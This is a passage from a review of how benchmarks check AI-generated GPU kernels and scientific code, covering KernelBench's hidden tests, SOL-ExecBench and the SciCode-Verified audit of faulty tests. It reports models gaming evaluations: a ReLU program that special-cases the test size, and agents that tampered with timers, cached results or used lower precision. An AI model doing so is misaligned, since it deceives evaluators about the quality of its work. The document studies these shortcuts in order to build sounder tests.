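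GPT-5.5's kernels ran 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average under the standard protocol, but only 0.88 times as fast under the new one. Much of this drop is unrelated to correctness, because Zhang and colleagues also let PyTorch use TF32, which speeds up matrix products by rounding their inputs to fewer digits. On the short sequences of operations, this faster baseline reduced the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then reduced it only to 0.85. On single operations, where matrix products matter less, the hidden tests reduced the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster baseline then reduced it to 0.90.

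In 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one model passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. The inputs multiplied by −1 caught the most failures. For example, GPT-5.5's program for ReLU returned its input unchanged when the array had the size used in the test. This is correct for positive numbers and takes almost no time, so the program scored a speedup of 374. One such result raises the geometric mean speedup over 100 tasks by about 6 percent.

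Du and colleagues report that KernelBench-Verified detects 8.5 percentage points more of the faults they planted than the official check does. Its new inputs account for 4.0 of those points and its smaller tolerance for 4.5. It never changes the array size, so it cannot detect faults that appear only at other sizes.

Zhang and colleagues gave each model one attempt at a time, without feedback. Agents that test and revise their kernels have more chances to find weaknesses in a check. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran such agents on 235 tasks from recent AI models. Automatic checks and a language model that read the code rejected 589 submissions.

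| What the submission did | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated in lower precision than the task allows | 259 | 6.4% |
| Tampered with the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Did work where the timer could not measure it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returned stored results from an earlier run | 67 | 1.6% |
| All rejected submissions, including rarer types | 589 | 14.5% |

Only the first type exploits the numerical tolerance. Half precision is faster than single precision, and its rounding error falls easily within the 1 percent tolerance. The other types affect how speed is measured, so a better comparison of numbers would not stop them. The counts include only the cases the checks found, so they may be too low.

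To limit the use of lower precision, Lin and colleagues set a separate tolerance for each workload. For bfloat16 and single precision, they run the reference program repeatedly on random inputs, work out the absolute tolerance required, and add 25 percent. This is much stricter than a fixed 0.01, but it may reject a correct kernel that differs more from the reference because it adds numbers in a different order. Their harness also rejects all-zero outputs when the reference's output is not all zero, but that rule alone would not catch the softmax kernel that wrote 0.3 percent of its output.

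*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) is also designed to prevent an agent from adapting its kernel to inputs it has already tried. It generates array sizes and values from secret random seeds, one for the trial runs and another for the final grade, and varies the distribution of the values.

According to its description, errors too small to fail at any single element can also add up across the output. Suppose a kernel should return a million ones and every result is too large by 0.005. Each result passes a tolerance of 1 percent, but their sum is wrong by 5,000. Errors of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, changing the sum by only about 5. Comparing the sums can therefore reveal a systematic error that an element-by-element comparison misses.

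### Shortcuts, bugs and legitimate specialisation

A kernel that fails a stricter test may be an attempt to cheat, or it may just contain a bug. GPT-5.5's ReLU program looks like a deliberate cheat because it checks for the exact size of the test array and contains a correct kernel for every other size. The one-pass variance formula in another GPT-5.5 program, described earlier, is more likely an ordinary bug because it is a popular shortcut.

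Specialising for one array size can also be legitimate. The KernelBench prompt gives the exact sizes the kernel has to handle, and programmers often fix the size in advance so the compiler can produce faster code. Zhang and colleagues keep the sizes unchanged for this reason. If a benchmark varies the sizes, its task description should include this, or the benchmark will reject kernels that meet the prompt's requirements.

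A kernel can also legitimately skip work that the result does not need. One of GPT-5.6's kernels in the study by Agarwal and colleagues multiplies two upper-triangular matrices, which have only zeros below the diagonal. Their product has the same form, so the kernel computes just over half of the output and leaves the rest at zero. The PyTorch version computes the whole product and then sets the entries below the diagonal to zero.

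In three KernelBench tasks, the correct output is always zero. One of them takes the maximum of each row, which leaves a single number, and then subtracts that number's mean, which is the number itself. A generated kernel can skip the computation, return zeros and score a speedup of 30 to 200 times. Zhang and colleagues removed all three tasks because they are useless as tests, even though such a kernel is correct.

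Lower precision is the hardest case to classify. Lin and colleagues permit it if the inputs and outputs keep their required formats and the result meets the strict tolerance, because some calculations do not need 32 bits. Lowering precision can therefore be a good optimisation in one task and a violation in another, so the task description has to specify the required accuracy.

Some shortcuts survive stricter tests. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the 453 programs that were still faster than PyTorch after all their corrections. Both models flagged the same six programs, and a review found that four were shortcuts and two were legitimate specialisations. When the researchers removed the test inputs and sizes from the prompts and generated the programs again, the four shortcuts no longer worked.

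### A more accurate reference and varied shapes

Sarkar computes the expected values in double precision and rounds them to the kernel's number format. The tests cover many array shapes, including awkward ones such as rows of 3 or 1,025 elements. Each operation and number format has its own absolute tolerance.

One of his examples is a softmax kernel that loads each row into a block whose length is a power of two and fills the unused places with 0. It should fill them with minus infinity, because the exponential of minus infinity is 0 while the exponential of 0 is 1. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the faulty kernel returns 1/4 for each element instead of 1/3. A row of 256 elements fills its block, so the fault has no effect. The kernel failed on 13 of 30 random shapes, 6 of 10 awkward ones and none of 10 regular ones.

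Sarkar tested 15 correct kernels and 9 with planted faults, and the method classified all 24 correctly. After he added one more of each kind, the results were the same on five types of GPU.

This test is small, and Sarkar chose the faults himself. Catching some of them would not require a better check. One kernel omits the factor of one half from GELU, a common neural network function, so it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84 for an input of 1. KernelBench would reject this kernel with either tolerance, but the simple benchmark check Sarkar used for comparison accepted it. His results therefore overstate how much the method would add to KernelBench.

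A more accurate reference also leaves open how wide the tolerance should be. Shah and Shrestha describe a second paper by Sarkar that sets the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the errors of correct kernels. This raised the share of faulty runs detected from 73.2 to 82.4 percent, but it also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct runs, while the previous tolerances had rejected none.

### Requirements without a tolerance

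Shah and Shrestha avoid part of this problem with requirements that a kernel either meets or violates. One is that a kernel must propagate NaNs and infinities as the reference program does. This would catch the all-zero softmax, because PyTorch returns NaN for a row that contains a NaN, while the faulty kernel returns 0.

A kernel also must not reuse the memory of an earlier result. One accepted matrix-product kernel returned the same storage on every call, so a program that called it twice and then read the first result would get the second instead. A harness that checks each output before making the next call doesn't detect this error. Reusing the storage also saved the time needed to allocate new memory, which helps explain the kernel's recorded speedup of 4.04.

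In the audit of 2,638 accepted kernels described earlier, 39.5 percent violated at least one such requirement. Most of these kernels failed the test that uses NaNs and infinities as inputs. Without that test, the share is 8.7 percent, which is the more informative figure for tasks that guarantee finite inputs.

Even a requirement with no tolerance can be disputed. Shah and Shrestha run each kernel five times and require bit-identical output. Of the kernels they could test this way, 4.9 percent failed. But Shanmugavelu and colleagues showed that the last digits of a correct parallel sum can change from one run to the next, so failing this test is a fault only if the task requires repeatable results.

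These requirements also cannot detect an ordinary wrong number, so the audit includes tests with tolerances as well. For a sum of N terms, Shah and Shrestha derive the tolerance from the way rounding errors accumulate:

atol ≈ 4 × ε × √N × scale,

where ε is twice the unit roundoff and the scale is the typical size of the data. For 4,096 terms in single precision and a scale of 1, this gives 3e-5, about 300 times stricter than 0.01.

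They also ran KernelBench's check on the same 2,638 kernels. With the original tolerance, it accepted 93.7 percent, including 1,487 kernels that failed at least one of the audit's tests. Of these, 958 violated a requirement that has no tolerance. Only 14 kernels failed KernelBench's check and passed the whole audit. The later tolerance of 1e-4 reduced the 1,487 to 1,263, so most of the disagreement comes from what is tested rather than the width of the tolerance.

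Shah and Shrestha examined 31 of the disputed cases by hand and judged 16 to be broken, 8 to depend on the choice of tolerance, and 7 to fall outside what the audit should cover.

### Proving that two kernels are equivalent

A proof can cover every possible input instead of a selection. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, a tool that compares a generated kernel with a reference kernel. Volta runs both with symbols in place of numbers, which gives a formula for each output element, and then checks whether the two kernels' formulas are algebraically equal.

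Take a softmax of two numbers, x and y. A simple kernel produces the formula

eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ)

for the first share. A kernel that subtracts the maximum m produces

eˣ⁻ᵐ / (eˣ⁻ᵐ + eʸ⁻ᵐ).

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by eᵐ gives the first, so the two are equal for all x and y. An all-zero kernel would produce the formula 0, which equals neither.

Volta records which threads read and write each memory location between barriers, so it also detects missing barriers, which tests often fail to catch. It found such faults in three kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. It proved that a convolution kernel written by a language model and three matrix-product kernels written by Claude Code were equivalent to their references. Checking the formulas took less than three minutes in each case.

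The proofs treat all numbers as exact real numbers. A checker that followed floating-point arithmetic strictly would reject almost every optimised kernel, because adding in a different order changes the last digits. But exact arithmetic hides rounding errors and overflow. Volta would accept the simple softmax as equivalent to the protected one, although the simple one overflows when an input is large. Volta also ignores conversions between number formats, so it cannot detect when a kernel calculates in half precision, which is the most common violation in SOL-ExecBench.

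Each of Volta's proofs applies to only one array size. Volta also compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way. It doesn't support square roots, which most normalisation kernels need, or kernels such as sorting, where the data determine which instructions run next.

Proving a kernel correct also doesn't show that the surrounding program uses it. GPT-5.5's ReLU program contains a correct kernel, which a proof could verify, but the program never calls it on the test array. Running the whole program on negative numbers exposes this.

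## Correct programs that the tests reject: the SciCode audit

KernelBench's weaknesses mostly let wrong programs through, whereas the main problem with SciCode, a widely used benchmark of scientific programming, was that it rejected correct programs. The strongest models of mid-2026 seemed stuck at about 60 percent of its steps. After an audit corrected the tasks and tests, most of these models passed about 90 percent or more.

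### Research problems divided into steps

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) contains 80 problems from 16 scientific fields, mostly taken from scripts that scientists had written for their own research. The problems are divided into 338 steps, with a median of three per problem and a maximum of 15. For each step, the model receives a description, a function signature and a docstring, and writes a function that later steps can use. It may also receive background text by scientists explaining the relevant theory and formulas. Fifteen problems are for development, which leaves 65 problems with 288 steps for testing.

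SciCode has two kinds of tests. Numerical tests compare a program's output with the output of the scientists' reference program. Domain-specific tests check whether the program reproduces a published or theoretical result. For example, a simulation of the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that influence their neighbours, should show a sudden change at a temperature of about 2.269 in the model's units. A mistake in the reference program cannot affect this number.

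Each problem went through three rounds of validation. At least two scientists from the same field checked the question, the solution and the tests, and a scientist from another field checked whether the text contained everything a solver needed. GPT-4 then attempted the steps, and the scientists tightened any numerical tests that its wrong programs had passed.

This procedure was better at finding false acceptances than false rejections, because models rarely wrote a correct program that a faulty test could reject. Without the background text, the best model in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 26.0 percent of the steps and solved 4.6 percent of the problems.

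The testing company Artificial Analysis still includes SciCode in its index of model intelligence, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, republishes the company's scores. On the SciCode leaderboard in July 2026, the top four models passed 58 to 60 percent of steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol tied with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 56 percent.

### How false rejections compound

SciCode counts a problem as solved only if every step passes. If the tests wrongly reject a correct step 5 percent of the time, and these errors are independent, a correct five-step solution passes with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent.

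| False rejection rate per step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 86% |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 46% |
| 15% | 61% | 44% | 9% |

In practice, a faulty test usually rejects the same correct program every time, so the errors are not independent. The number of problems affected then depends on how the faulty tests are spread. Ten faulty tests in one problem affect only that problem, but they can affect ten problems if each is in a different one.

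### The audit

In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited all 65 test problems. For each problem, a specialist ran the reference solution against its own tests, looked for defects in the problem's text, expected values and tolerances, and corrected any it contained. A second specialist then had to reproduce each defect and try to refute the correction. The team removed one problem, about focusing a laser beam, because its description did not determine a unique answer.

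The audit found 263 defects, counting the removed problem as one. The other 262, which the table covers, are in 63 of the 64 remaining problems. A scientific defect takes knowledge of physics or mathematics to recognise, while a surface defect is a slip in the text or code.

| | Can reject correct programs | Test too weak | No effect on the verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 150 | 6 | 21 | 177 |
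| Surface | 42 | 2 | 41 | 85 |
| Total | 192 | 8 | 62 | 262 |

The 192 defects in the first column affect 155 of the remaining 287 steps and 58 of the 64 problems. A correct program can still pass despite these defects, because the model that wrote it may happen to choose the convention that the test expects. Seed 2.1 Pro solved 17 of the 64 problems in their original form, and only six of the 64 had no such defect, so at least 11 of the problems it solved had one.

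Many surface defects are missing pieces of text. One task gave the reduced Planck constant as "times 10⁻³⁴ Js", without the number in front. Scientists had checked the problems for missing constants, so this text may have disappeared later, when the developers converted the problems into a dataset. In another task, a misplaced parenthesis made the test far too weak:

`np.abs(energy - energy_ref < 2)`

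Python evaluates the comparison first, and it is true for every energy below the reference value plus 2, so a program could return minus one million and pass.

### Seven kinds of scientific defect

| Kind of defect | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated convention | 77 | sign of the last entry in a QR factorisation |
| Wrong formula, label or expected value | 33 | −2 instead of +2 in a rotation formula |
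| Dependence on one random sequence | 22 | energies from diffusion Monte Carlo |
| Test that does not distinguish right from wrong | 14 | symmetric input for the Lanczos method |
| Tolerance too narrow | 13 | relative tolerance of 1e-15 |
| Text contradicts expected value | 9 | boundary of an image filter |
| Expected value that cannot be reproduced | 9 | laser beam passing through a lens |

**Unstated conventions.** One task asks for the QR factorisation of a matrix A. This means writing A as a product QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. Householder's method produces these zeros with one reflection per column. The last column of a square matrix has nothing below the diagonal, so a program can either stop there or apply one more reflection, which changes only signs. Both of these factorisations are correct:

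[[3, 1], [4, 2]] = [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]] × [[5, 2.2], [0, 0.4]]

[[3, 1], [4, 2]] = [[0.6, 0.8], [0.8, −0.6]] × [[5, 2.2], [0, −0.4]].

SciCode's test required the last entry of R to be −1.498, so a program that returned 1.498 failed. Hu and colleagues added the missing instruction to the task. They could instead have changed the test to multiply Q by R, compare the product with A, and check that both matrices had the required form. That test would accept either sign without a change to the task's wording. They did use this type of test for a task that separates mixed signals, where the order, sign and scale of the recovered signals are arbitrary.

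An unstated convention can even make a more accurate program fail. In a task about the energy levels of a quantum oscillator, the reference program tries energies on a coarse grid and returns the first one past each level. For the lowest level it returns about 1.0289, but the exact value is 1, so a program that refines its answer fails. Stating the rule in the task makes the test fair, but then a program must return the less accurate number to pass.

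**Wrong formulas and values.** An optics task uses a formula for how a wave's components change under rotation. The printed formula had −2 instead of +2. A rotation must preserve the wave's total strength, but the coefficients from the printed formula did not. With the sign corrected, the coefficients agree with the known values to 1e-14. SciCode's expected values came from the wrong formula, so the test rejected programs that used the right one. The category also includes wrong labels in the text, and the audit's log marks 7 of its 33 defects as having no effect on the verdict.

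Diffusion Monte Carlo estimates the lowest energy of a quantum system by moving, copying and deleting a population of random walkers. SciCode's tests of a helium program fixed the random seed and compared the whole sequence of energies, so a program that copied its walkers in a different order failed even if its average energy was right.

The corrected test accepts a mean energy within 0.05 hartree (the atomic unit of energy) of −2.9037, a statistical band like those described earlier. A correct program deviated by only about 0.01, so it passes easily. But the band is wide enough to also accept a program that stops at the simpler Hartree–Fock approximation, which leaves out part of the interaction between the two electrons and gives about −2.862.

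**Tests that distinguish too little.** The Lanczos method finds eigenvalues of a large matrix by building a set of perpendicular vectors. It repeatedly multiplies the latest vector by the matrix and removes the parts that point along earlier vectors. SciCode's first test used a starting vector that reads the same forwards and backwards, and a matrix that treats both ends alike. Multiplication then preserves the symmetry, as in this smaller example:

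[[2, 1, 0], [1, 2, 1], [0, 1, 2]] × (1, 2, 1) = (4, 6, 4).

Symmetric vectors of length 3 have only two free entries, so the method can find at most two perpendicular ones. In SciCode's test the limit was four, but the test required six. After the fourth vector only rounding error is left, so the expected values for the last two are arbitrary, and a faulty program can pass. Replacing the starting vector with an asymmetric one makes all six well defined.

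**Some tolerances are too narrow.** A task on the electrons in a layered material compares a calculation on a 101 × 101 matrix with an exact formula, at a relative tolerance of 1e-15. This allows a difference of about 4 to 9 ulps, although Hu and colleagues describe it as below double precision. That would be enough for a few operations, but they estimate a rounding error of 1e-13 or more for the whole calculation, so the test rejects correct programs. They widened the tolerance to 1e-8.

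Another test uses the reference program's rounding error as the expected answer. It calculates a second derivative of the helium wavefunction numerically and by formula, then compares the discrepancy with one stored from the reference program. The numerical derivative divides by the square of a small step, so a step of 0.0001, for example, turns a rounding error of 1e-16 into one of 1e-8. Two correct programs round differently, so their discrepancies differ. The corrected test for a similar task only requires the discrepancy to be below 0.01.

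**Contradictions and values that cannot be reproduced.** The instructions for an image-filtering task said to exclude a boundary frequency, but the reference program included it. Programs that followed the instructions failed because their filter differed from the expected one at only about 0.45 percent of the pixels. In the task about a laser beam and a lens, none of four standard methods reproduced the expected value, which also contradicted a later step of the same problem. Hu and colleagues recalculated both expected values to match the text.

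### Scores after the corrections

Hu and colleagues tested twelve models in June and July 2026 on the original and corrected versions of the 64 problems. They used the same harness for both and supplied the background text.

| Model | Steps, original | Steps, corrected | Problems, original | Problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
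| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.6% | 92.0% | 18.8% | 84.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 92.3% | 25.0% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 50.2% | 90.2% | 17.2% | 78.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.9% | 91.3% | 23.4% | 76.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
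| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 84.3% | 15.6% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3% | 83.7% | 9.4% | 68.8% |

Step accuracy rose from 45–60 percent to 84–98 percent, and problem accuracy from 9–27 percent to 69–92 percent. One failed step still fails the whole problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed only 5 of the 287 steps (1.7 percent), but each was in a different problem, so it failed 7.8 percent of the problems.

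The rankings changed as well. Seed 2.1 Pro solved the most original problems but came sixth on the corrected ones. Kimi K3 led on the original steps but came tenth on the corrected ones. These changes are smaller than they look, because each model had led by a single problem or step, and most scores come from one run. A clearer change is the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which grew from two problems to eight.

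### Two sets of libraries

Hu and colleagues ran each program with NumPy and SciPy versions from 2024 and from 2025, and accepted it if it passed with either. They report the effect for four models. Accepting either version allowed 7 to 9 more of the 287 steps, and at most two more whole problems, to pass per model.

Numerical differences did not cause most of these failures. The 2024 environment lacked the plotting library matplotlib, which one problem imports in code shared by all its steps, so every program for that problem crashed. In another problem, a SciPy function returned numbers in a higher-precision format that the older NumPy could not process. The rule applied to both versions of the benchmark, so it does not explain the rise in scores.

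Library changes also made some expected values obsolete. In five steps, the unchanged reference code returns different values in a modern environment. After the expected values were recalculated, all four models went from failing to passing in four of them. Hu and colleagues, who did the recalculation, do not include these five steps in their count of defects.

### Did the corrections make the tasks easier?

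Hu and colleagues write that their corrections do not reduce the scientific difficulty. They tested part of this claim by regrading the models' original programs with the corrected tests. The models wrote these programs before the text changed, so any gain comes from the grading alone.

| Model | Original programs, original tests | Original programs, corrected tests | New programs, corrected tasks and tests |
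|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 160 | 200 | 273 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 165 | 196 | 279 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 152 | 175 | 265 |
| GLM-5.2 | 144 | 168 | 242 |

The numbers are steps passed, out of 287. The original tests rejected at least 40 of the 200 GPT-5.5 programs that pass the corrected tests, a false rejection rate of 20 percent. For the other three models, the rate is 13 to 16 percent. The number of problems that GPT-5.5 solved rose from 13 to 25, so the original tests had rejected about half of its complete solutions. The true effect is probably larger, because 16 steps now require a different function signature or return format, which can make an old program fail even if its science is correct.

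But the new grading accounts for only 20 to 35 percent of the total gain. The rest, between 73 and 90 steps per model, appeared only when the models read the corrected text and wrote new programs. Random variation between runs is unlikely to produce such a large gain in all four models, so most of this remaining gain must come from the corrected text.

Some of the added text only settles arbitrary choices that even an expert would have had to guess, such as whether to count from 0 or 1. Other additions supply part of the science. In a problem about tiny particles held by light, one correction adds the formula for the stiffness of the trap. Claude Opus 4.8 left this stiffness out when it worked without the background text. In a problem about graphene, a correction adds the formula for a matrix and the rule for which atoms to include. A researcher might regard these additions as necessary specifications,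 but they also give the model something it would otherwise have had to derive.

The models depend heavily on such information. Without the background text, GPT-5.5's step accuracy on the corrected benchmark fell from 95.1 to 82.6 percent, and its problem accuracy from 90.6 to 65.6 percent. The text can help even when it only repeats the problem statement. One problem specifies an unusual version of a finite-element method, and three models replaced it with the textbook version unless the background repeated the equations.

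The audit therefore shows that the original scores were much too low, but not that the corrected tasks are as difficult as the originals. Hu and colleagues did not run the experiments needed to separate these effects. They could ask outside specialists to mark each addition as an arbitrary convention or as scientific help, and then test the models with only the conventions added.

### Reviewing one's own corrections

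The auditors also wrote the paper and reviewed all the corrections themselves. The second reviewer saw the first's findings, so the process does not measure how often two specialists would independently find the same defects. The total of 262 defects also depends on the counting method, because the auditors identified 109 during the review and recovered the other 153 by comparing the original files with the corrected ones.

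At least one entry in the audit's log looks misclassified. In a task about light absorption in a semiconductor, two expected values were 0 and the third was around 1e-27, so a program that always returned 0 passed the whole step under NumPy's default tolerances. The log lists this among the defects that make tests reject correct programs, but here the tests accepted an incorrect one.

Some corrections are also questionable. The original test for a simulation of a particle in a laser trap ran random simulations and required a ratio between 0.95 and 1.05, so a correct program could occasionally fail by chance. Hu and colleagues fixed the random seed, which makes the verdict repeatable but, as explained earlier, does not prevent false rejections.

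Some outside evidence suggests that the basic problem is real. Users had already reported overly strict tolerances and reference solutions that failed their own tests. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, ran the reference solutions for the 15 development problems, which Hu and colleagues had not audited, and 2 of the 50 steps failed. The exact scores on the corrected benchmark are less certain because they depend on the auditors' decisions about what to specify and accept. Their change log is public, so other specialists can check these decisions.

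### Can language models find such defects?

Dong's November 2026 study asked models to look for faults in generated programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs for SciCode steps, and GPT-5.6 Terra read each one eight times without seeing the tests. Dong counted a program as flagged if any reading reported a serious fault. A direct test would instead give a model the original tasks and count how many of the 262 logged defects it finds.

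When the prompt presented the whole research problem as the task, the auditor flagged 87.7 percent of the programs that failed SciCode's tests, but also 68.7 percent of those that passed. Some of its objections were that the code for a single step did not solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the prompt to focus on the step, the figures fell to 72.8 and 36.0 percent. Dong used the original tests, so some of the programs that failed may have been correct.

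Disagreements between the auditor and the tests could point to defects in the benchmark. With the prompt focused on the step, GPT-5.6 Terra and a second auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, found no fault in 19 of the 81 failing programs in any reading. Two language models then judged that in 13 of these 19 cases the text did not determine the value the test expected. No human checked these judgements. Underdetermined values were also the most common kind of defect in the audit by Hu and colleagues. Dong also examined 20 objections to programs that had passed and found that some pointed to contradictions in SciCode's instructions or to tests that were too weak.

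In another experiment, Dong prepared 74 short reports of SciCode results, each in two versions, one clean and one with a planted error. The auditor flagged 12 of the clean reports, and 8 of those flags were correct because Dong had made a mistake in preparing those reports. Simply rerunning the programs missed four of the 74 planted errors, because the correct outputs were close to zero and the changes fell within the default absolute tolerance of `np.allclose`.

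Repairing a defect is harder than detecting it. Dong took 32 failing programs for short Python tasks outside SciCode and had a model add the rule that seemed to be missing from each task. The model was given the inputs on which the program failed, but not the expected outputs. Its rule contradicted the hidden tests completely in 23 cases and partly in 2 more. A model that detects an unstated convention may therefore still need the expected value to identify which convention the test uses. That value can be wrong, as the rotation formula was, so someone also has to check the science.
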